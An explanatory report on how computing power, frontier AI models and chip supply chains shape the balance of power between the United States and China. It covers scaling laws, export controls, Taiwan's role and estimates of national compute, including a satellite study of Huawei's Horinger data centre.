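# Algorithmic capacity as a source of state power: computing power, AI models and the balance between the United States and China

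## What is algorithmic capacity, and how could it give a state power?

Algorithmic capacity is a country's or a firm's ability to train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. It has three ingredients: computing power (compute), which comes from specialised chips in data centres; existing trained models; and the know-how to build better ones. The United States and China both treat it as a strategic asset because they believe the country with more of it will have a stronger economy, stronger armed forces and more leverage over other states. That belief combines a technical claim, that more compute yields more capable AI, with a political one, that more capable AI yields power. Researchers have measured the technical relationship for years, but the political one is much harder to observe.

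### Making and running a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached. It is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculations whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Developers set these numbers by training the model. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the network trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), has it predict each next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly whenever the prediction is off. In post-training, the developer makes the model useful by giving it worked examples to imitate or by using reinforcement learning, which means setting it tasks and rewarding successful attempts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, pre-training takes weeks or months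 on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The chips are mostly graphics processors, or close relatives of them, which do many multiplications at once. Developers wire thousands of them together in a data centre to work as a single machine. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI hardware and models, estimates that the site Anthropic and Amazon run at New Carlisle has roughly 700,000 times the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The site has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost about $35 billion. By November 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had overtaken it as the largest site, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

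Inference is running a trained model to get an answer or carry out a task. Every answer uses compute, so a country that has trained an excellent model but has few chips to run it on can serve only a limited number of users.

### Counting compute

The unit of computation for AI models is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide estimates the total computation used in training by multiplying the number of chips by the peak speed of each, the time they run, and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they achieve. Utilisation in large training runs is typically 30 to 50 per cent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

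Meta's Llama 3 makes a convenient example, since Meta disclosed far more about it than most developers do. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) the company describes training its largest version on up to 16,384 H100s at about 41 per cent utilisation. The peak speed of an H100, which CodeSOTA's *H100 SXM* (2026) takes from Nvidia's datasheet, is 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Over 67 days that comes to:

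16,384 chips × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.41 × 86,400 seconds per day × 67 days ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This matches the total that Meta reports. The 67 days are that total divided by the chips' daily output. The calendar time would have been longer, because Meta logged 148 interruptions from faulty processors alone. The total can also be calculated without knowing anything about the hardware. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, and 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens again makes 3.8 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI prefers this second method wherever a developer discloses enough, because utilisation is often a guess.

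Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. At that rate, inference for Llama 3 would use as much compute as its pre-training did once users had run about 47 trillion tokens through it.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 13 times as much as Llama 3. The leading developers publish little about how they build their models, so the list may well be missing larger runs.

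A FLOP total measures computation already performed. The usual measure of the hardware a firm or country holds is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database calculates it by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure uses rated speeds, and two chips with the same rating can perform quite differently in practice. The sales figures also include chips that are not yet installed. The measure is still good enough to convey scale. If 700,000 H100-equivalents ran at the speed Meta achieved per chip, they would complete Llama 3's pre-training in about a day and a half.

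### Why more compute has meant better models

The case for treating chips as a source of capability goes back to an experiment at OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and recorded each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. When compute was split well between model size and data, loss fell smoothly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the training compute. A tenfold increase in compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and a further 11 per cent reduction requires another tenfold increase. Returns diminish steeply but predictably, and the curve held over eight orders of magnitude. This gives companies a reason to pay for larger computers, because they can forecast how much their models will improve.

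Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on making models bigger. With ten times the compute, they recommended 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 models and found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, each by a little over three times for ten times the compute. They traced part of the disagreement to a training setting that the earlier team had kept fixed, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. To test their rule, they built Chinchilla with the same compute as an existing model called Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, over seven points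 better than Gopher. The gain came from know-how rather than extra compute, and any laboratory in any country could read how to reproduce it.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word, but governments compete over how useful models are. Meta's engineers tried to link loss to performance for Llama 3. They first used small models to estimate how loss falls as compute grows, then estimated how success on a test of science questions rises as loss falls. The second relation is S-shaped, so a modest fall in loss can raise the score a lot. Their forecast extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of compute and only slightly underestimated the full model's performance. The result is striking, but it comes from one test with known answers and is weaker evidence about open-ended work.

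Since about 2024 a growing share of progress has come from elsewhere than bigger pre-training runs. Reinforcement learning is one source. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, note that OpenAI used over ten times as much compute for it in its o3 model as in o1. Over more than 400,000 chip-hours of experiments, mostly on mathematics problems, they found that success rates follow a curve of this form:

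R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling that training approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B is the steepness of the climb. The team correctly forecast one run's course up to 100,000 hours from its first 50,000. The ceiling depended on the method. Doing one step of the calculation with greater numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. More chips therefore bring a developer closer to the ceiling, but raising the ceiling takes better methods. These experiments used models well below frontier size. Newer results at larger scale show the same upward slope, but not yet where it ends. In October 2026, *MiMo-V2.6*, a report on two Chinese models, described coding scores that rose as the developers spent more on reinforcement learning, from 58.4 to 72.6 for the larger model and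 from 48.7 to 65.7 for the smaller.

The other source is the compute a model uses when it answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they can write more steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the capability gains of 2025 increasingly to post-training and this extra inference, whereas earlier gains came largely from scaling up pre-training. A state therefore still needs chips after a training run ends. The same hardware determines how good a model its developers can build, how many copies they can run, and how long each copy can work on a problem.

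### From chips to power over others

In the argument that algorithmic capacity gives a state power, each step depends on the one before. A country with chips and the know-how to use them can produce frontier models. Its firms, government agencies and armed forces use the models, which makes the country richer or militarily stronger. This added strength changes what other states can do or are willing to do.

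Efforts to turn computing power into state power can fail at any step. A rival with fewer chips may build a nearly equal model by using better methods or by training on the outputs of someone else's model. A country may have the best model in the world while its ministries and factories barely use it. Even a country that has a real advantage and uses it daily may fail to sway an opponent that adapts, finds an ally or retaliates.

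Some writing on the subject does not examine these links. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) map how electricity, water, skilled workers and chips feed a nation's AI development, and how an adversary might attack each of them. The map helps show where a country is vulnerable, but they assume that AI becomes an instrument of national power. In their model, a country's total computing speed determines how much of that power it has, so the model cannot test whether compute produces power.

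The word "power" covers different things, which is part of the difficulty. Clancy and Naugle use it for all the resources a nation can draw on to pursue its goals, including chips, models and engineers. Because analysts can count these, most published comparisons of the United States and China compare resources. For example, *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15 per cent.

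Power can also mean the ability to deny others something they need. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, while compute depends on chips, which are physical objects that a supplier can withhold. Before the current AI boom, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman had examined how states turn corporate infrastructure and supply chains into weapons, and *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) applies their work to AI companies. A country can have the power to deny without much compute of its own. The Netherlands is not an AI superpower, but the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

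Finally, power can mean getting results, either by making another government do what it would otherwise not have done or by defeating it in a contest it would otherwise have won. Neither having resources nor denying them to others guarantees such results. IAPS offers the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941 as a precedent for controlling compute. It is a fair precedent for denial, since Japan could not replace the oil. But the embargo did not make Japan withdraw from China, as Washington wanted, and within five months Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor.

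### How governments took up the idea

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Washington's focus on chips came a little later, and one of its clearest advocates was Ben Buchanan, then a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Buchanan's 2020 CSET paper, *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, summarises the field in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The triad is data, algorithms and computing power, and Sastry and colleagues add the people who make the three work together. In an article for *Foreign Affairs*, Buchanan argued that policymakers focused on data and algorithms, where China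 was doing well, and neglected compute, where one nation could have real leverage over another.

Buchanan joined the White House staff in 2021. In late 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he said he had arrived believing in the central role of computing power, but that it was a hypothesis he could not prove. The US government acted on it anyway. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to send China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them.

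## Why is computing power treated as a strategic resource?

The October 2022 rules restricted chips and the machines that make them, but not datasets, research papers or trained models. The argument for restricting hardware is that AI developers need it and cannot copy it, and that very few companies know how to make it.

### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Sastry and colleagues write that a government can control compute because it is excludable, detectable and quantifiable, and because a handful of companies dominate its supply chain.

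Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A developer has to own chips or rent time on them, and the owner can end a rental by cutting the connection. Two developers also cannot use the same capacity at once. Access to published ideas cannot be controlled in this way, as the US government learned in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

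Large clusters of chips are detectable because they need conspicuous buildings and a great deal of electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2023 only about 140 data centres worldwide were in the same size class as the Microsoft site in Iowa, the type of facility used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up their rated speed, and so can write rules with numerical thresholds, whereas they have no comparable way to rate engineers. Sastry and colleagues scored compute high on all four properties, and did not score data, algorithms or skilled people high on any.

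Governments have less control over computing power outside the largest sites. Servers are small enough to smuggle, and in August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors announced indictments of nine people for sending servers with high-end Nvidia chips to China. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, August 25, 2026* (2026), the accused included one employee of Nvidia and two of the server maker Super Micro. A trained model is also a file, so a thief can copy it and run it on far less hardware than its developer needed to train it. A government that controls chips therefore has a lot of control over who can build frontier models and serve them to millions of people, but much less over who can run a single copy.

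Computing power is strategically important only if AI developers need many chips, and their spending suggests that they do. IAPS cites a report that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. Some object that scarcity makes developers more efficient, but IAPS replies that companies would be selling their chips if having fewer were an advantage overall. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that the larger American stock of chips would still matter greatly for transforming the economy.

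### The chip supply chain

Nvidia designs most AI chips, and IAPS puts its market share at 80 to 95 per cent. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, which it uses itself and rents out through its cloud, so sales figures understate its position. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, estimates that Google holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Both companies are American, so Washington can forbid them to sell to a particular country. Nvidia also benefits from CUDA, the software that most developers use to program its chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese alternatives as unstable and poorly documented.

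Nvidia and Google own no chip factories, so they send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer. TSMC made over 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips in 2025, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026). Its nearest rival is Samsung of South Korea, which had about a tenth of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020. Taiwan's government has direct authority over TSMC, but the United States also has leverage over it. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that TSMC depends on equipment from America and its allies. The United States also claims legal authority over foreign-made chips if their makers used American technology, and since 2022 it has used that claim to stop TSMC selling advanced chips to China.

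TSMC in turn depends on ASML. A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a wafer, and finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength. ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, less than a tenth of the previous generation's, and no other company makes them. Developing them took decades and billions of dollars. The Dutch government licenses their export, and in 2019, under American pressure, it declined to renew ASML's licence to ship one to China. Washington also has some leverage because the machines contain American parts. A manufacturer without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips by exposing each wafer several times on older machines, but this is significantly less efficient.

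The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Almost all HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, so Seoul and Washington have leverage over its supply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory the share could be around 1 per cent by 2028.

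The United States is the only country with some control over each of these steps, but it needs help from the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan to block access to all of them. Japan is also important because it supplies silicon wafers and other materials.

China has chokepoints of its own further upstream. It has about 90 per cent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, and more than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy originate there. Even that small share matters, because a factory can stop if it runs out of one cheap material and has no other approved supplier. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025), by a commission that advises the US Congress, says that China also makes about half of the world's printed circuit boards, on which finished chips are mounted. AEI's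 *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) concludes that self-sufficiency is not realistic for the American chip industry, and recommends second suppliers and mineral reserves instead.

### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) provides the usual theory of how a state uses such a position to coerce others. It starts with networks, which consist of nodes, such as banks or companies, and the ties between them. In many economic networks, a few nodes, called hubs, end up with far more ties than the rest because newcomers connect to whichever node already has the most users, and because large nodes learn faster and work more cheaply. Businesses create these hubs for efficiency, and the governments with authority over them only later discover that they can use them as instruments of state.

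A government can use a hub to collect information that passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could watch every inmate. A government can also deny an adversary the use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that allow the government to exercise that authority.

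They compare two networks to show why institutions matter. Banks around the world send payment instructions through SWIFT, a messaging service based in Belgium. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds, and in 2012 European and American pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. As long as they agreed, Washington and its allies could therefore use SWIFT both as a panopticon, to watch others, and as a chokepoint, to exclude them. On the internet, the United States could make American companies hand over data, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering them to cut another country off.

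Control over chips gives the United States more power to deny access than to monitor use. The 2022 controls are a chokepoint in Farrell and Newman's sense, but the government of a chip's maker cannot see what its owner computes. Cloud companies can see who rents from them, and Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring them to report large training runs, but a chip installed abroad reveals much less. Farrell and Newman's theory also has to be extended to cover chips, because they studied finance and the internet in detail and mentioned supply chains only as a place where anecdotes suggested something similar. The hubs of the chip supply chain lie in several countries, so American power over it depends on agreement among allies even more than it did with SWIFT.

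Critics of this view of power expect dependence to run both ways. Farrell and Newman attribute that position to Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who argued that the world has many possible hubs and that lopsided networks even out over time. Recent events give the critics some support, because China has shown that it can threaten a chokepoint and bargain with it. On 9 October 2025 China imposed export controls on rare earths, and three weeks later, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, it suspended them for a year as part of a trade truce. The Institute for the Study of War, in its *China-Taiwan Update, October 31, 2025* (2025), judged the suspension a short-term measure within a long-term strategy to hold back American technology.

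A chokepoint may also weaken with use, because a country that has lost access once has a strong reason to build a substitute. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, describes a report that found this happening in China. The finding is consistent with Farrell and Newman, who claim only that networks resist change in the short to medium term. How long Washington can use a chokepoint depends partly on the product, since a substitute for an EUV machine takes far longer to develop than a new source of circuit boards.

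### How far the comparison with oil and steel holds

IAPS compares computing power with oil and steelmaking capacity. Like them, it is scarce and has both economic and military uses. Chips have become much faster, but demand has outgrown supply. IAPS finds that a flagship Nvidia chip costs three times as much as one did five years earlier, after adjusting for inflation. A few countries hold most of the world's computing power. Governments can also cut off each other's access to it, as the United States cut off Japan's access to oil in 1941.

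Comparing compute to oil understates how concentrated the supply of compute is. Dozens of countries pump oil, and a buyer who loses one supplier can usually find another at a higher price. Farrell and Newman exclude commodities with many suppliers from their theory for this reason. EUV machines have only one supplier, so a buyer who loses access cannot get them elsewhere.

Computing power is much less like oil in how long it lasts. Oil keeps for years in a tank, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that data centres replace their chips and servers every three to six years, mainly because newer ones do more work for the same money and power. At that rate, an owner must replace between a sixth and a third of its hardware each year just to maintain its position. Companies must therefore keep buying hardware to preserve the American lead in compute. The largest US technology companies will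 spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026, according to the same paper.

An embargo on chips works more slowly than one on oil, which makes it a poor way to force a quick concession. Oil is used up as it burns, so an army without new deliveries comes to a halt when its reserves run out. A chip already in a data centre keeps working until it fails or its owner retires it. A country cut off from new chips therefore keeps the computing power it already has, but its rivals move ahead. The damage builds up over years, which gives the country time to find smugglers, rent chips abroad or build factories.

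Chips also differ from oil in being manufactured, so a country without a chip industry can try to build one, as Taiwan did from the 1970s onwards. Steel is a better comparison in this respect, because states can also build steelmaking capacity. But many industrial countries have learned to make good steel, while only a few companies have ever made leading-edge chips.

Computing power also differs from oil in who owns it. In most of the big exporting countries of OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, the government owns the national oil company and can order it to pump less. Private companies own most AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The US government can stop these companies exporting chips, but they use the computing power in their data centres for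 their customers and their own research.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues nevertheless see a parallel with OPEC. They argue that a country or bloc that hosts even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI compute could do real harm by credibly threatening to take it offline. Users cannot stockpile AI capability as they can oil, so an interruption would hurt at once. The point about users is sound, but a host is in a weaker position than an oil producer. As the researchers concede, a host does not automatically control the models on its soil, and it depends on foreign suppliers for hardware and updates. An OPEC member that cuts production can sell the oil later, whereas a host that switches off a data centre loses the income for good while the chips age, and the foreign owner would be unlikely to send it newer ones.

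### Taiwan and the cost of losing it

The supply chain depends more on Taiwan than on any other place. Taiwan makes only 18 per cent of the world's chips but has 92 per cent of the capacity to make the most complex logic chips, which do calculations, according to a 2023 US International Trade Commission working paper summarised by ITIF (2025). The United States had none of that capacity in 2022, although TSMC has since started production in Arizona. The paper estimated that a major disruption to the chip trade with Taiwan would raise American prices for logic chips by 59 per cent.

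China would suffer more than the United States from such a disruption, according to a report that Daniel Carey of Epoch AI published in October 2026. Carey modelled both a Taiwan shock and a wider decoupling, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The estimate comes from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other industry. These tables can trace chips that reach a buyer inside other products. Suppose a carmaker spends $1 on chips for every $100 of cars, and another $10 on electronic units whose own makers spend a fifth of their revenue on chips. The cars then contain $3 worth of chips, two-thirds of which do not appear in the carmaker's own purchases of chips. For a whole economy the calculation is:

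x = y + Ay + A²y + … = (I − A)⁻¹y

Here y is the list of final goods that people buy, A is the table of inputs each industry needs per dollar of output, x is the total that every industry must produce, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The term Ay covers the direct inputs, A²y the inputs to those inputs, and so on. Economists can then remove Taiwanese chips from the model and see how much of each country's production relied on them. China's greater exposure is consistent with its factories putting imported chips into much of the world's electronics.

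Bloomberg Economics (2026) reached a similar ranking from a broader scenario. It estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 per cent of global output. China's economy would shrink by 11 per cent and America's by 6.6 per cent, a ratio of about 1.7. The two ratios measure different things, because a war would also disrupt trade and financial markets.

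Estimates from input-output tables share several weaknesses. The basic method assumes that industries use inputs in fixed proportions, so it can overstate the harm from a shock by ignoring stockpiles and substitutes. It can also understate the harm, since a missing part worth a few dollars can stop a production line. The tables are often old. The January 2024 version of Bloomberg's model, described in The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, relied on trade data for 2018. The tables also group chips into broad categories, so OECD economists built newer ones for *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* that separate semiconductors from other computers and electronics.

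A more serious problem for algorithmic capacity is that a dollar of chips for washing machines counts the same as a dollar of chips for training frontier models. China's exposure across its whole economy is therefore a poor guide to its exposure in AI, where the ranking may well be reversed, with the United States more exposed. American developers get nearly all their best chips from TSMC. Chinese developers have had no legal access to TSMC's most advanced production since 2022, so they have less to lose if it stops. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* warns that fighting over Taiwan would put American AI companies' future at risk.

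Taiwan's chip industry has long been called a "silicon shield" because China would harm itself by attacking its own supplier. Lawfare argues that export controls may be weakening the shield by cutting China off from Taiwan's best chips. The figures from Epoch AI and Bloomberg suggest that much of the shield remains, because Chinese industry still needs Taiwan's other chips and an open trade route. But a government that cared more about the AI race than about a year's growth might accept the economic loss. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* sees a potential advantage for China. It argues that the United States would generally have no good options if China took control of Taiwan, even peacefully, because supporting Taiwanese resistance could cause economic turmoil that American voters would not tolerate for long.

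## How is national computing power measured, and how large is the US lead?

No public register lists the AI chips in each country, so every figure for national computing power is an estimate. Estimates of the American lead over China published since 2025 range from 5:1 to more than 20:1. They differ mainly because some researchers count the chips that a country's firms own, while others count the chips on its territory or the chips its developers use. The date of an estimate also matters, because the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that pace, a total that is six months old is about 45 per cent too low.

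### Sales and ownership

AI chips are easiest to count from their designers' accounts, because so few companies design them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage among the sources for its sales database. In the simplest case, a researcher divides a designer's revenue from a chip by the chip's average price to get the number sold, then converts that number into H100-equivalents.

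The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gave the world total from this database as over 15 million in January 2026. Figures that Epoch AI published in April imply about 22 million at the end of 2025. The two figures may well be compatible, since companies report their sales with a delay and a stock that multiplies 3.3-fold a year grows from 15 million to 22 million in about four months.

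*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman) describes the database as a record of aggregate shipments. At launch it covered five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and left out smaller Chinese ones. It also does not show where a chip went after the sale.

Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips by dividing sales among buyers, using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own studies of large data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, nearly 4 million of them as its own TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. This was less than any of the top American hyperscalers owned, and the Chinese share had been falling.

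China's figure is this low partly because Epoch AI counted only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China, leaving out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) also cautions that the database tracks ownership, not usage. Ownership is a poor guide to usage, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on.

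### Customs records

Another approach is to track chip shipments across borders. Almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, so researchers can use trade records to trace where the chips go next. Epoch AI combined customs data with estimates of China's own production and found that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

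Drawing on the same study, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new computing power rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China had about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of their computing power, because it relies more on slower chips. The average chip in China therefore has about half the rated speed of the average chip elsewhere, so counting chips instead of operations per second makes China look almost twice as strong.

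The American share by location, 72 per cent, is almost identical to the 71 per cent of world computing power that the five big American hyperscalers own. The match is partly a coincidence, because the two figures count different chips. Microsoft's chips in Europe count only towards the hyperscalers' share, and chips that smaller American cloud companies own in the United States count only towards the share by location.

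For China the two methods disagree by a factor of nearly two, and smuggling probably accounts for much of the difference. Trading in restricted chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) explains, so importers there have little reason to hide them from Chinese officials, whereas exporters elsewhere have strong reasons to hide them. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

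Customs records also cannot show whether a chip is running. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, so the stored chips have about half the computing power of all the chips that Chinese firms officially owned at the end of 2025. Researchers might include them when counting sales to Chinese buyers, but would leave them out when counting chips in use.

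### Lists of clusters

The older figures of 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China come from a list of about 500 known clusters of AI chips. Pilz and colleagues compiled the list for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) from public sources such as company announcements and news reports, and estimated that it covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity.

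Because coverage is so low, the shares depend heavily on which clusters become public. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's cluster data up to July 2025 and treated the Chinese numbers as a lower bound, because they included only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. The cluster data can still give China a larger share than the sales data do, because they also omit most American capacity. If the true ratio of American to Chinese capacity had been 9 to 1, a list that included Chinese clusters at nearly twice the rate of American ones would have shown 5 to 1. China's share has also declined since July 2025, so part of the difference is real change.

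The list is more useful for studying individual machines, such as how fast the largest ones grow. The sales and customs data are more reliable for estimating national totals because they start from nearly all the chips made.

### Measuring a data centre from its cooling

Satellite images let researchers check a site without relying on its owner. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the building must remove. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 processors and draws over 100 kilowatts, compared with the 10 kilowatts common for racks in ordinary data centres, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The cooling equipment sits on the roof or beside the building, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes the massive chillers as hard to hide.

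Epoch AI first finds a data center through news, satellite images or earlier research, then studies detailed images and any building permits and company statements. From that evidence, it uses models to estimate power capacity, computing power and cost. Estimating computing power from power capacity usually requires assuming which chips are inside. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, researchers typically use the energy efficiency of the chips that the company buys most. Colossus 2 is an exception because its owner disclosed the types and numbers of its chips.

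Disclosures need checking too. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Musk announced the site had reached one gigawatt, while Epoch AI's images showed cooling for only about 350 megawatts. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check alongside permits and company publications. The images work best for very large, purpose-built sites. A few racks of AI servers in an ordinary building are much harder to spot, so adding up the known sites does not give a national total.

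### The Horinger study

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good test of the method because the company has not published how many chips it holds. For *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) bought high-resolution images of the campus's three zones. The buildings in all three zones have three storeys and look nearly the same. But in the North zone, one of the buildings they show has only three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and its neighbour has no visible cooling. Cottier and Bye concluded that these buildings were unlikely to contain powerful AI chips and left the zone out.

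That left four apparently finished buildings with dense cooling, two in the South zone and two in the West. Cottier and Bye identified the type and size of each cooling unit, added up how much heat the units could remove, and estimated that the buildings could power 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Huawei's documents mention servers designed mainly for training and running large models, which supports the view that much of this capacity was for AI.

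Cottier and Bye then had to work out whether the buildings were in use. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had left coloured ghost images, which indicates they were turning. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running. The fourth showed no sign of activity, and they expected it to start by December 2026.

No satellite can see which chips are in a rack, so they turned to Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales. They assumed that chips go into service four months after their sale, and filled each building with the models Huawei was selling at the right time. The first building received a mixture of two generations, the Ascend 910B and the newer 910C, and the others only 910Cs. This gave 105,000 of the newer chips and 8,000 of the older ones in operation. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C has about 0.76 times the speed of an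 H100:

105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100-equivalents

With the older chips, the total comes to about 81,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much, and one-fourteenth is 7 per cent.

Cottier and Bye's estimate has a wide 90 per cent confidence interval, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. To check whether the estimate was plausible, they compared it with Huawei's total sales. Horinger would have taken about 11 per cent of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026, which is a lot for one campus but believable for a flagship. The check is useful but not fully independent, because the same sales estimates determined which chips went into the model.

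Even at the top of the range, the American site is about eight times as large. Cottier and Bye also searched for other large AI data centres in China and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Unless they missed a much bigger one, the gap between the two countries' largest data centres is wider than the gap between their national totals. Colossus 2 alone has nearly as much computing power as all the chips that Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025.

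### Reconciling the ratios

Much of the disagreement between published ratios disappears when the counts start from the same date. Epoch AI says that 660,000 smuggled units made up roughly 3 per cent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million H100-equivalents. The five American hyperscalers held 71 per cent of these, or 15.6 million. Public allegations of smuggling to China covered nearly 300,000 units, about a quarter of what the country had bought legally or made itself, which implies an official stock of about 1.2 million. That is 5.5 per cent of the world total, in line with the ownership data.

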